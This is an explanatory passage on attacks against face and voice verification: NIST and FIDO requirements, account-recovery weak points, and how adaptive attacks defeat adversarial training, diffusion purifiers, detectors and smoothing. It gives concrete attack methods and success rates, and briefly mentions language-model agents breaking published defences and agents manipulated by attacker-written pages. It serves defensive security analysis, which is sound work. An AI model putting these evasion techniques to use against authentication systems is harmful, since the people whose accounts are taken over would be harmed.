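An online service checks a user's face once and then starts a session, so that the user doesn't have to show it for every click. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) sets out NIST's rules for logging in to US government services over a network. After a successful login, the service creates a random secret of at least 64 bits and shares it with the user's browser or app. The browser sends the secret back with each request, usually as a cookie, and the service treats whoever holds it as Alice. The service doesn't check her face again until the session ends or it asks for a new login.

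The logs then show that Alice logged in with her face at 9:14 and changed her postal address at 9:16. An investigator who trusts the face check has little reason to doubt the later entries, and Alice may find it hard to prove that somebody else changed the address.

A service can still detect the attacker by monitoring the session, for example by checking whether the typing rhythm, location and device fit the user. Temoshok and colleagues allow this monitoring but don't require it. Once a service discovers the intrusion, it has to turn off the face login and also cancel any access tokens, which let apps act for the user and can remain valid long after the session has ended.

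### A phone, a bank, a border and a door

| Setting | What else the attacker needs | What he gains | Who might notice | What others can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | The phone | Messages, photographs and some apps | The owner, who misses the phone | The owner can lock or erase it, but not recall copied data |
| Remote bank login or recovery | The user name and often the enrolled phone; for recovery, perhaps a forged document | Money, or lasting control of the account | The bank's fraud team, or the user after a notification | The bank can close the session and may recover some payments |
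| Staffed border gate | A passport with a photograph that matches him | Entry to the country | An officer | The police have to find him |
| Unattended door | To get to the door, and sometimes a badge | Whatever is inside | A colleague, or someone who watches the recording later | The company can change access rights, but not undo a theft |

A thief who unlocks a phone with a mask may be able to get into its apps the same way. Temoshok and colleagues require a separate face check when a user activates a login key on the phone, even if the phone is already unlocked. But both checks may accept the same face, so a mask that passed the first has a good chance of passing the second.

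An automated border gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. A false match lets the attacker into the country and records the entry under the passport owner's name. Officials cannot then end the attacker's access by closing a session, as they could with an online account. A border officer's main advantage over the software is being able to look at the whole person and ask questions.

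If the unattended door opens for anyone on file, a stranger doesn't have to claim a particular identity, so failed attempts can't be counted against any one user's limit. The system has to count failures at the door instead. NIST's login rules don't apply, because they exclude access to buildings.

### What a second factor adds

Suppose a bank accepts a login only if the face matches, the liveness check passes and the request comes from the enrolled phone. An attacker has a video of Alice. With invented numbers, the video matches her 90% of the time, and 10% of matching attempts pass the liveness check. In 5% of the cases that pass both, the attacker also has her phone. If M, L and D stand for these three events, his chance is

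P(M) × P(L | M) × P(D | M and L) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0045,

or 0.45%. Without the device requirement, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, twenty times as high.

The 5% is an average over very different attackers. A stranger in another country may have almost no chance of getting the phone, while a flatmate can pick it up from the kitchen table and has plenty of photographs of Alice. For anyone already holding the phone, the chance of success is 9% again.

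Retries can undo the gain, depending on the second factor. If the attacker must hold the phone, retrying doesn't help him get it, so his chance never exceeds 5%. But some services only send a request to the phone and wait for the owner to tap "approve". Temoshok and colleagues describe attackers who send such requests repeatedly until the owner gives in. Suppose Alice has a 5% chance of approving each request, independently of the others, and attempts at the face check are also independent.

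| Attempts | No second factor | Attacker must hold the phone | Alice can approve each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 61% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 5.0% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 5.0% | 99% |

In the last column, 21 attempts are enough to bring the attacker back to 9%. The service can prevent this by making Alice transfer a code between the two devices instead of tapping a button. She could still type the code into a fake website that passes it on to the real one. A cryptographic key on the phone prevents this relay if the login protocol ties the key's response to the genuine site.

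An attacker can also try many accounts once each. At 0.45% per account, 10,000 accounts would yield about 45 successes, and limiting attempts per user would not stop him. A key stored in each owner's phone makes this much harder, because he would need thousands of phones.

### How many attempts are too many?

Temoshok and colleagues require face login systems to limit failed attempts. A system with liveness detection that meets their requirements may allow ten consecutive failures. After that, it must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and after 100 failures it must turn off face login. Without such liveness detection, the limits are five and 50 failures. Organisations may set lower limits.

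These limits work reasonably well against ordinary strangers. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a hundred attempts give a stranger at most a 1% chance of getting in, though a hundred guesses at a six-digit code would give only 0.01%. The limits protect much less against a good fake. If each attempt has the example's 9% chance of success, an attacker would have a 25% chance of getting in within three attempts and 61% within ten, and could make all hundred in about 45 minutes. The real chances are probably lower, because a fake that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason.

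Also, a successful login normally resets the count of failed attempts, so the flatmate could try a few times every day without reaching the limit, as long as Alice logs in before the next day's attempts.

A very strict limit would let anyone lock Alice out by failing on purpose. The rules therefore let services use increasing delays, or consider the location and timing of requests, before they disable anything.

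### Fallback and account recovery

A second check makes an attack harder only if the attacker has to pass both. If the attacker can choose between them, the second check is another way in. NIST's rules always require an alternative to biometrics, which is fair to people whose faces the system handles badly or who don't want to use it. But the alternative has to be about as hard to beat as the face login it replaces.

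The same applies when a user loses her phone. Temoshok and colleagues call recovery the weak point of many login systems, partly because call centres are expensive and organisations choose cheaper, less secure methods. For an account with two-factor login, they accept any of three methods:

- two recovery codes that the user obtained in different ways
- one recovery code and one login method that still works
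- a repeat of identity proofing, the process by which the user originally proved who they were

If the provider has kept a good face image or a copy of the identity document, then during account recovery it may repeat only the part of proofing that links the person to the identity, which can be a face comparison. An attacker with a convincing fake of Alice could then register his own phone without touching hers, so the device requirement would no longer protect her. If he succeeded 0.45% of the time at the normal login and 2% through recovery, his total chance could be as high as 2.45%, and more than four-fifths of it would come from recovery.

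The provider must notify the user of every recovery and support at least two notification addresses. The notification helps Alice discover the fraud, but the money may be gone before she reads it. Temporarily blocking large payments from a newly registered phone would give her time to object.

### Why a mistake at enrolment lasts longer

A false match at login gives the attacker one session. He has to fool the system again for the next one unless he uses the first to change the account. If he passes a check at enrolment or recovery, he can put his own face or phone on file under Alice's name. Every later login is then a correct match, as it would be if he had replaced her stored template, and session monitoring may learn his typing rhythm and usual location as hers.

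Alice may not know that the account exists, as in the unemployment frauds that used stolen names. The companion volume on identity proofing, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), therefore requires the provider to send a notice to an address it has validated, usually a postal address or phone number. The notice must explain what to do if the recipient never took part in the identity proofing. The provider must also have a procedure for handling complaints and recovering compromised accounts.

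Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, he similarly warns that weak onboarding "creates a big back door for attackers".

### A face can't be reissued

Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless. Alice can enrol again after her template leaks, but the new template will be close to the old one because it comes from the same face. A picture that an attacker rebuilt from the old template may therefore still match. She also uses the same face at every other service, but could choose a different password for each.

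A provider can still revoke a good deal. It can cancel the phone's key, end open sessions, delete the stored template and stop accepting Alice's face. It can also store the template in a form that it can replace. In a simple version, the provider picks a secret rotation R and stores Ry instead of y. At login, it applies the same rotation to the fresh template x. A rotation leaves angles unchanged, so

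⟨Rx, Ry⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩,

and the system makes the same decisions as before. If the stored templates leak but R does not, the provider can choose a new rotation, and the stolen vectors no longer match anything.

This protects the database but doesn't make the face secret. An attacker with a photograph of Alice can show it to the camera, and the system will apply the new rotation for him. Temoshok and colleagues recognise that template protection can make biometrics revocable. They still allow biometrics only in a limited role, partly because few products with such protection are available, anyone can take a picture of a face, and the FMR doesn't account for active impersonation.

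### What NIST requires

The login volume (SP 800-63B-4) and the proofing volume (SP 800-63A-4) both date from July 2025. NIST wrote them for government services, but other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. Both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| | Face login | Remote identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical second factor, such as a phone or security key | Shall | Not part of the face check |
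| FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better | Shall, in every demographic group | Shall overall |
| Limit on false non-matches | Should be below 5% | Shall be 1% or better |
| Liveness detection | Shall | Shall |
| Fewer than 7% of fakes accepted | Should | Shall |
| Checks for a genuine camera | Should; shall if a server compares the faces | Shall |

The 7% limit applies to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of fakes that pass both the liveness check and the face match. This limit is high, because an attacker who succeeded 7% of the time would have about a 52% chance of getting in within ten independent attempts. The required second factor therefore matters more than the recommended liveness result.

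Proofing has the stricter liveness rule, which makes sense because a mistake at enrolment lasts so long. NIST also requires providers to look for virtual cameras and altered devices, and to check all submitted media for signs of forgery. In a video interview, staff must ask for random actions, such as moving an object between the face and the camera. People who compare faces must practise on realistic cases, including twins and relatives, and pass a new assessment every year.

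The login volume is stricter about demographic differences. It requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every group, while the proofing volume lets a group's error rate be up to 25% worse than the overall rate. If the overall rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a group's rate may therefore be as high as 1 in 8,000.

A certificate may still refer to the older rules. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, now offers assessments against both new volumes, but companies certified under the previous revision can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. A buyer should ask which revision a certificate covers, because the new revision added requirements on injection attacks.

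### What a FIDO certificate means

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* describes two programmes, one that tests biometric components for login and one that tests software that compares a selfie with an identity document. A vendor has to meet the requirements only if it wants the certificate. The table gives some of the limits in version 4.1 of the Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

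| Certificate | False acceptances in the laboratory test | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Login component, BioLevel 1 | 1% | 15% |
| Login component, BioLevel 2+ | 0.01% | 7% |
| Selfie and document, Level 1 | 1% | 7% of any type, 4% overall |
| Selfie and document, Level 2 | 0.033% | 7% of any type, 4% overall |

At the lowest level of the login programme, a certified product may accept more than twice as many fakes as NIST recommends. The laboratory uses 25 people at that level and verifies only a 1% false acceptance rate. The vendor must also document a rate of 1 in 10,000 itself. Version 4.1 is inconsistent about which of the two middle levels requires a laboratory result of 1 in 10,000, so a buyer should ask for the measured rate as well as the level.

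These rates apply to a transaction, which may include several attempts. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five transactions before it asks for a PIN or another method. The chance of a false acceptance before that point could therefore be up to five times the certified rate.

Version 5.0 makes the selfie programme stricter to bring it closer to NIST's rules. Biometric Update reports that Stephanie Schuckers said in October 2026 that Level 2 tests now need more people and have lower limits for false acceptances and false rejections.

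### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest obligations, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces, but not verification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of verification in all four settings above: unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank, passing a border gate and entering a restricted area.

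The door stays outside this category even if it compares each face with everyone on file, because people knowingly step up to the camera. A border gate that also compared travellers with a criminal database would fall inside it. The draft explains that verification probably has only a minor effect on fundamental rights, compared with systems that can scan many people without their involvement. That is a sensible way to rank surveillance risks, but a poor guide to how much an impostor could steal. The draft's examples of systems outside the category include doors at critical electricity facilities, although such a system could still be high-risk under another part of the Act.

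Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. An ordinary face login has to comply only if the system is high-risk for some other reason.

The obligations don't apply yet even to high-risk systems, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already in use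 by those dates need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

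## Which defences of the model hold against an attacker who knows them?

The EU's AI Act calls for measures against adversarial examples but doesn't specify which ones work. Researchers have proposed many defences against altered pictures, but many of them failed as soon as somebody designed an attack specifically for them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if it is designed against a specific defence after that defence is complete. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence but must stay within stated limits, such as how much the picture can change. If the developer then improves the defence, the attacker may adapt again.

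Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen defences that leading conferences had recently published. The original evaluations of those defences had included adaptive attacks, but had not been thorough enough. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so a defence that survives a standard set of attacks may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

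A test can also overstate security by reporting each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. The test would report a 50% success rate for each, but an attacker who tries both would succeed on every picture. A fair test counts a picture as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it.

In 2020 Tramèr's group concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attempt them, and the agents broke 13% to 21% of real published defences, depending on the language model. Newer models are much better at programming than the early-2025 models tested, so defenders should not count on a shortage of experts to protect them.

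### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Let w be the model's parameters, vᵢ the i-th training photograph, nᵢ the name of the person in it, and L the model's error. The developer solves

minimise over w: (1/N) Σᵢ [ maximum over d of L(w; vᵢ + d, nᵢ) ], with |dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

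In the inner step, the maximum, the developer searches for the permitted change d to each photograph that most increases the model's error, usually with projected gradient descent. In the outer step, the developer adjusts w to reduce the error on these altered photographs. The two steps alternate throughout training because a change that fools the model may no longer work after w is adjusted. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used nine attack steps per photograph, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

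They compared this defence with ordinary face models and with simple treatments of the picture. For each pair of strangers, they searched for the smallest change that produced a match. The table gives the median size of that change, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. The stronger attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches directly for the smallest change that works.

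| Model or defence | Accuracy on LFW | Change needed, repeated gradient steps | Change needed, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary models | 98.2–99.7% | 0.41–0.73 | 0.39–0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 91.3% | 2.37 | 2.14 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 2.73 | 2.51 |

Adversarial training forced the attacker to change the picture at least three times as much. It worked even better against the kind of attack used in training, which has the same limit on the change to every pixel value. To impersonate someone, these attacks had to change pixel values by 10 to 13 steps instead of about one.

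An accuracy of 91% is far too low for a login, though. When Kim and colleagues tested four adversarially trained models in 2025, they also set each model's threshold to maximise its accuracy. At those thresholds, the models accepted only 60% to 88% of genuine pairs, but also 7% to 17% of pairs of strangers. Faces made on a surrogate model matched in 4% to 83% of attempts. At a stricter threshold, with an FMR of 1 in 1,000, such faces matched in at most 12% of attempts, but the models also locked out about half their users or more. Part of their resistance therefore came from rejecting most faces, including those of genuine users.

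Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kind of change it saw in training. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, added the patterned spectacle frames of 2016 to photographs of ten people. Under a strong attack, the best adversarially trained model recognised fewer than 40% of the faces. Even without an attack, it recognised fewer than 70%, about 20 percentage points below the original model.

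These were dodging attacks on digital pictures, so they don't show how often somebody could impersonate a chosen person. The same kind of training worked much better against small changes to the whole picture, which suggests it had prepared the model for the wrong attack. The researchers then trained models on pictures with a small rectangle of arbitrary content, and those models resisted the frames much better. This is probably the most useful form of adversarial training against accessories, but it gives no reason to expect protection from a projector that lights the whole face.

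### Must a robust model be less accurate?

The loss of accuracy could be unavoidable or a weakness of current methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mathematical argument that it can be unavoidable. For some kinds of data, a model can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but every robust model has to ignore those clues.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a picture contains 10,000 weak clues about whether two faces match. Each is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for a match or −0.03 for a non-match. A single clue is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

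An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves the average from −300 to +300, which makes the sign wrong 99.87% of the time. A robust model would have to rely on a stronger clue that the attacker can't shift so easily. If that clue is right only 95% of the time, robustness lowers accuracy by almost five percentage points.

The theorem applies to certain kinds of data, and nobody has shown that faces are among them. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran's alternative explanation, that accuracy falls because a robust model needs to be more complex than the models in use. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) adds that training on extra unlabelled pictures can improve the trade-off.

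Results for face models partly fit this view. Yang and colleagues found that larger networks resisted attacks better, and that among ordinary models, the more accurate ones were no less robust. People recognise faces well and don't notice the tiny changes that fool a network, so an accurate method that resists such changes seems possible.

But nobody knows how to train one yet. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of objects and animals, a method in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reached 82.76% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 50.71% under attack. The paper also reports that when an earlier method used a stronger attack during training, its accuracy under attack rose only from 50.70% to 51.09%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by more than three points. A company buying a face login today should expect a more robust model to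 be less accurate, even if this trade-off turns out to be avoidable.

### Cleaning the picture first

A developer can try to remove the attacker's changes from the picture instead of changing the model. For example, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Most researchers use the word "purification" for cleaning every picture, but *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) uses it only for cleaning pictures that a detector has flagged. Cleaning only flagged pictures avoids damaging genuine ones, which would cause the system to reject more real users.

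How well JPEG compression appears to work depends heavily on the attack. In the *RobFR* table, it seems to help against repeated gradient steps, but under the stronger attack the change an attacker needs to make falls to 0.67, within the range for undefended models.

An attacker may have trouble computing a gradient through JPEG compression because it rounds numbers. The usual solution is to run the compression normally but compute the gradient as if it left the picture unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works well for compression and blurring because they change the picture very little. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested AI agents reading pictures of web pages, an attack adapted in this way cut the agents' accuracy with JPEG compression as the defence from 40.0% to 8.3%. Adding random noise to the picture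 did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker averaged the gradient over several random draws. Random resizing did well in *RobFR*, but it would need a test like this before anybody relied on it.

More ambitious purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The purifier adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, and the network then removes the noise, which should leave an ordinary picture of the same thing. DiffPure is a well-known purifier of this kind. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its inventors reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

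In *DiffBreak* (2024, revised 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found two reasons why such figures were too high. Earlier attackers had computed the gradients through the purifier incorrectly. Testers had also cleaned each altered picture only once, although the noise is random and the result can vary between tries. When they corrected the gradients and counted an attack as successful if any of ten tries fooled the model, accuracy behind DiffPure fell from 89.06% without an attack to 17.19% under attack.

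At a login, an attacker could resubmit the same picture after each failure. When one attempt with a fake fails, later attempts with it often fail too, but this defence draws new noise each time, so a picture that failed once may pass on a later attempt.

Taking a majority vote over ten cleaned copies raised accuracy to 39.45%. Kassis and colleagues then revised their attack to make smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. Random noise doesn't hide these changes as well, and accuracy fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. They also retested a newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, with standard attacks and correct gradients, and measured an accuracy of 2.73% instead of the reported 92.67%.

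These experiments used pictures of objects, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, so impersonating a chosen face would probably be harder. Newer purifiers may also do better. *TARO* (2026) reports that its method stays substantially more accurate under the smooth attack, which reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0%. But this result, like DiffPure's 70.64%, comes from the defence's own designers.

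### A detector is another model to attack

A login could also leave the picture alone and reject it if it looks manipulated. Developers train a second network on clean and altered pictures, and it gives each new picture a suspicion score D(v). The attacker now needs a picture with a high similarity score s(v) and a low D(v). If she has both networks, she can maximise

s(v) − λ · D(v),

where the constant λ determines how much weight she gives to avoiding suspicion. The software that computes the slopes of s can compute those of D just as easily. The extra condition leaves her fewer pictures to choose from, so she may need a larger change or fail against some victims, but she can use the same method as before.

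Liveness detection can unintentionally serve as such a second network. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) reports that liveness software stops many adversarial faces designed to fool only the recognition model. The paper therefore proposes an attack on both models at once.

### The 2025 challenge

The best recent comparison of such defences for faces is the *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, which Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues ran for a biometrics conference. Teams in the detection track had to tell altered pictures from clean ones, and teams in the resilience track had to recognise people despite the changes.

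The organisers supplied photographs from LFW and CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, along with versions altered by ten attack methods. Five are variants of the gradient sign step. Two, C&W and L-BFGS, search for the smallest change that works, and DeepFool looks for the shortest way across the model's decision boundary. JSMA changes only the most influential pixels, and the last is an evolutionary search that needs no gradient.

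The final test used good-quality photographs like those in visa applications, with 11,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 100,000 pairs of strangers. The organisers altered the photographs with four methods, only one of which had been among the ten. Two of the three new methods were crude. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other changed the most significant bits of the pixel values.

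The BioLab team won the detection track. Its small network learned to recognise each of the ten attacks separately and then added up the scores. It missed 0.19% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones, which would be 347 false alarms in 10,000 honest logins. Team-Roma wrongly flagged 0.43% of clean pictures but missed 8.73% of altered ones, mainly because its detector was poor at recognising the black grid.

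The resilience track ranked entries by (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate and EER, the equal error rate, is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The table shows the better of two similar entries from Gradient Ascent.

| Team | Defence | EER on clean pictures | Impersonation success, by method | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
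| Team-Roma | Blurring the picture | 4.11% | 6.1% and 19.8% | 0.512 |
| Gradient Ascent | A network that restores damaged pictures | 12.90% | 10.9% and 13.9% | 0.424 |
| SaeidUCC | Adversarial training | 39.24% | 47.1% and 46.8% | 0.239 |

Even the winning model made far more errors on clean pictures than a real login could tolerate. This also makes the attack success rates hard to interpret. If the organisers measured them near the equal-error threshold, about 4% of ordinary strangers would have matched Team-Roma's model without any attack, so its 6.1% attack success rate would be only slightly higher than that baseline. Adversarial training's last place is weak evidence about the method in general, because SaeidUCC's model could barely recognise people even without an attack.

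More importantly, the attacks did not adapt to the defences. Tremoço and colleagues computed the gradient attacks on a public ArcFace model that was not among the entries. This is a realistic test of an attacker who knows nothing about the login system. But blurring is a weighted average of pixels, so an attacker who knew about it could compute gradients through it, or use smooth patterns that survive it. BioLab's detector might likewise do much worse against pictures made to fool it. The challenge therefore shows which defences stop ready-made attacks, but its scores probably overstate how well those defences would work against an attacker who knows them.

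### Do several models help?

A login could run two recognition models, called an ensemble, and accept a face only if both report a match. This should help most against transfer attacks, which rely on the target resembling the attacker's surrogate. Suppose pictures made on a surrogate fool each model 30% of the time. If the models fail independently, the pictures fool both only 9% of the time. But if 90% of the pictures that fool one model also fool the other, adding the second model only lowers the attacker's success rate from 30% to 27%.

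The models in an ensemble therefore need to differ. Yang and colleagues found that altered pictures transferred well within a family of similar networks, and also between models trained with similar loss functions. Pictures made on FaceNet, which differs from the others in both respects, transferred worst. Using different training photographs probably helps too, since Kim and colleagues attributed the high transfer they saw on white faces to similar training collections. Both studies tested single models, so they are only indirect evidence about ensembles.

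An attacker can respond to an ensemble by using more varied surrogates. If she has both of the login's models, she can raise both scores at once, just as she can attack a recogniser and a detector together. Requiring two matches also locks out more real users. If each model rejects 1% of genuine attempts, the pair rejects up to 2%. Like hiding the score or using an unusual template space, an ensemble makes the login harder to attack from outside but gives much less protection once the attacker has the models.

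### Guarantees against small changes

The defences above are only known to withstand the attacks that people have tried. Certified robustness means there is a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the system's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

The best-known way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing, in the form proposed by *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer. The noise for each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

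Let p be the probability that the model rejects a noisy copy of a stranger's picture. A login has only two answers, so it accepts a copy with probability 1 − p. If p is above 0.5, the majority vote rejects the stranger, and it must also reject every altered version of her picture within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to probability p. There is no guarantee if p is below 0.5, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains.

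The formula holds because changing the picture by a distance r shifts every noisy copy by r. In the worst case, all the pictures the model accepts lie on the side the attacker is moving towards. The probability of rejection then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

For example, let pixel values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, so

R ≈ 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

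The guaranteed radius is too small to cover either of the invented attacker's changes. When she let herself in by changing all 37,632 pixel values by 0.01, she moved her picture a distance of √37,632 × 0.01 ≈ 1.94, six times the guaranteed radius. Her spectacle frames changed about 2,450 values by 0.12 each, a distance of about 5.9. To cover the frames even with p = 0.999, the system would need noise with σ ≈ 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white, which would make any face unrecognisable.

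Experimental results match the arithmetic. When Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik attacked smoothed models with the spectacle frames, accuracy fell below 20% even under relatively weak attacks. Smoothing is also slow, because the system has to run the model on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each image to estimate p.

Most certificates are for models that choose from a fixed list of classes, but a face login compares templates. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extended smoothing to templates. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) limited how fast the model's output can change, instead of using noise. In this model, the vector that becomes the template never moves farther than the picture does. If the vector has length m before scaling, changing the picture by r, where r is smaller than m, can turn the vector by at most arcsin(r/m).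 To turn it by 10 degrees, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.17 if m is 1, and 1.7 if m is 10.

Longer vectors therefore give a larger guarantee. Paik and colleagues found that a standard training method produced very small guarantees for typical face models, so they developed another method. Kim's team fooled the resulting model with newly generated faces, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

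The guarantee also doesn't cover masks and photographs. A good photograph of Alice differs from the attacker's own picture by much more than the small changes covered by a guarantee for his picture. If noisy copies of her photograph also match her reference, the certificate even guarantees that the model will keep accepting the photograph after small changes. Stopping this attack takes liveness and injection detection, or a second factor that the attacker doesn't have.

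## Do the same attacks work on other machine learning systems?

Many other systems act on a model's output, and attackers can choose that output in similar ways. Three examples, from most to least like a face login, are speaker verification, malware and spam filters, and language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an e-mail).

| System | Output the attacker wants | Input under the attacker's control | Feedback | What happens next |
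|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | "Same speaker" | A voice or recording | Accept or reject, sometimes a score | The caller gets into the account |
| Malware or spam filter | "Harmless" | The file or message | Whether it got through, sometimes a score | The program runs, or the message reaches the inbox |
| Language-model agent | An action the attacker has chosen | A web page, e-mail or document that the agent reads | Often only the visible effects of the action | The agent acts with the user's permissions |

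### Speaker verification

Speaker verification works almost exactly like face verification, except that the template comes from a recording. An attacker can change a sound wave in tiny steps, just as she can change pixels, so adversarial examples work on audio too. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that alters a recording so that it sounds almost the same as the original, but transcription software turns it into any text the attacker chooses.

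An impostor who has recordings of the victim can clone the victim's voice. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three freely available cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verifier's threshold so that it would accept 1 in 10,000 attempts by ordinary impostors. It accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the speech cloned by the three programs.

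A stricter threshold would not help much, because one high enough to stop the best clones would also reject many real callers. The clones' similarity scores averaged 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the verifier that Hong and colleagues describe is a standard design they trained themselves. They also don't report testing it over a telephone line, which could degrade a clone or hide its flaws. The study is good evidence that a low false acceptance rate doesn't protect against cloning, but it doesn't show how often a bank would accept a clone.

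Like a face login, a voice login needs a separate check for fakes. The best detector in the study had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three programs it was trained to recognise. On speech from eight other programs, the rate rose to 24.84%. With the detector set so that both kinds of error are equally common, the login would turn away about a quarter of genuine callers and let through about a quarter of the fakes. The second test used only 326 recordings, so its result is rough, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase would stop an old recording, but not a program that can turn any text into the victim's voice.

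An attacker may not need a recording of the victim. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the score-guided attack on face templates to voices. They used 50 prepared recordings instead of a hundred pictures, and their inverse model produces speech.

This attack succeeded against five open-source models 62% to 92% of the time at the equal-error threshold and 17% to 60% of the time at a stricter one. Neither threshold corresponds to a fixed FMR, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for faces. A slower version, which adjusted the voice after each round of scores, succeeded on all 100 test recordings for every model. It needed about 300 queries on average at the equal-error threshold and 800 at the stricter one.

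The attack succeeded mostly because of the inverse model. When the team gave the same kind of template estimate to YourTTS, an existing speech generator, at most 16% of attempts succeeded, even at the looser threshold. YourTTS produces natural speech but doesn't reproduce a template precisely enough.

The attack depends on seeing scores. Hwang and colleagues point out that hiding them from the screen may not be enough, because the server's reply to the app may still contain them. Limiting a login to a few failed attempts would stop both versions of the attack, as it would for face recognition.

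### Malware and spam filters

A malware detector computes features from a file, such as the permissions an app requests, and combines them into a suspicion score. According to *PhantomCall* (2026), the detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold, which varies between deployments. The attacker wants a false negative, so she has to lower the score below the threshold.

She also has to keep the program working, and this changes the search. Let V(m) be the set of all altered versions of a malicious program m that still do what she wants, D the suspicion score and τ the threshold. She needs

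an x in V(m) with D(x) < τ.

An attacker can shift every pixel value in a picture slightly in the direction that helps her, and it remains a picture, but a program may not run if she changes a few of its bytes. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) therefore describes the attacker as choosing from a list of separate permitted changes rather than from a continuous range.

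*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why the gradient is less useful here. The attacker can use it to find which features to change, but she generally can't turn the improved list of features back into a working program. She has to change the program itself and then see what features it has.

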